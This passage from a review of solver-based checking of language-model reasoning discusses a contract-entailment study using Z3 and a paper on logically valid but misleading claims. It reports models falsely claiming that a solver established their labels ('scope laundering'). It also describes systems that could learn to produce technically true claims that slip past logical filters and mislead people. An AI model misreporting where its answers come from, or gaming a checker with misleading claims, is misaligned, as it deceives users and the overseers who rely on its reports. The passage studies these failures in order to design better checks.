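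The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, so Wang and colleagues relabeled a sample using strict entailment. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. For example, one passage lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. That restriction doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of disclosure. Even with strict definitions, two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels.

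Five language models then translated the examples into logic. Wang and colleagues ran Z3 on the translations and asked each model to predict what Z3 would return. They also had the models classify the original text directly. They counted formulas with contradictory premises as unusable, so the wrong approvals in the last column come from formulas whose premises had passed a consistency test.

| Model | Accuracy from the text | Accuracy from the formulas, without Z3 | Accuracy with Z3 | No usable program | Neutral claims that Z3 found entailed, as a share of all examples |
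|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% | 11.3% |

The Z3 results look poor for three of the models, since always choosing the most common label would have been right 48% of the time. This is partly because unusable programs count as errors. Neutral claims were treated as entailed much less often with Z3. Claude made this error in 20.3% of all examples when it judged the text directly, compared with 3.9% when Z3 decided. The rate also fell by more than half for the other four models, although unusable programs account for some of that.

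Wang and colleagues describe three ways in which the models failed:

- **Scope laundering.** The model reported that a claim was entailed or contradicted, as if a solver had established this, when Z3 actually returned neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the unusable programs.
- **Implicit constraint blindness.** Z3 correctly found a claim entailed or contradicted, but the model overlooked a constraint in the formulas and missed it. This was rarer, at between 0.7% and 4.4%.
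- **Program synthesis failures.** The model wrote faulty Z3 code. After up to three attempts at repair, none of Claude's programs remained unusable, but 28.7% of Llama's did. The text also gives a 25.5% rate of code errors for Claude, but the appendix defines that number as Claude's share of wrong classifications.

Scope laundering can still produce the right answer. If the translation omits an assumption, Z3 will return neutral, while a model that fills the gap from general knowledge may give the right label. But the model's report is then false about where the label came from, and a reader would trust the label for the wrong reason. A safety check should therefore run the solver directly and never accept a language model's account of the solver's output.

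When Z3 leaves a claim open, Wang and colleagues suggest showing a lawyer the smallest set of assumptions that would settle it. This seems a good use of the lawyer's time, because the lawyer can accept or reject a specific assumption without rereading the whole contract.

### Valid conclusions that mislead

Suppose the premises are true, the translation is faithful and the claim really follows. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that the claim can still mislead people. Their example starts from one verified premise, "tariffs for France will go up 10%". A logical check would approve both of these claims:

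- "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." This follows because one side of the "or" is true. But readers tend to infer that other countries may face an increase, which nothing in the premise supports.
- "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." This follows because the "then" part is true anyway. But readers tend to infer that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase.

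Studies of human reasoning and conversation predict both inferences. People assume that a speaker who mentions an alternative or a condition has a reason to mention it. A bank's chatbot could therefore mislead a customer by writing "your transfer is allowed if you verify your identity" when the transfer is allowed without verification.

Chan and colleagues propose *claim expansion*, in which a language model lists the further conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim. The logical check then tests each conclusion, and the original claim gets a score based on the share that pass. They add that the language model shouldn't be trained to reason strictly by formal logic, since it has to predict how people reason.

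They present the idea without an experiment, and the scoring needs more work. If nine harmless inferences pass and one dangerous inference fails, the claim scores 90%. A safety check would work better if it required a rewrite whenever an important inference failed. It also needs a definition of "possible", because the premise about France neither states that other increases are possible nor rules them out.

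Chan and colleagues reject showing users the derivation as a solution, because many users couldn't spot a misleading step and wouldn't have time to look for one. They also expect that automated systems could learn to produce technically correct claims that get past a logical filter.

The solver is not at fault, because it checks whether a claim must be true if the premises are, not what people will believe after reading it. Chan and colleagues describe their method as a complement to logical verification, so the title's conclusion applies to checks that treat validity as sufficient for publishing an answer.

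The replacement test for vacuous passes can also catch some of their examples. Replacing "some other European countries" with "false" in the first claim leaves the claim about France, which still follows. Replacing the condition about interest rates with "true" in the second claim has the same result. Neither proof needs the added words, so the check could suggest the shorter answer, "tariffs for France will go up 10%". The test wouldn't catch another of their examples, "it is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%", which suggests doubt about something the premises state outright.
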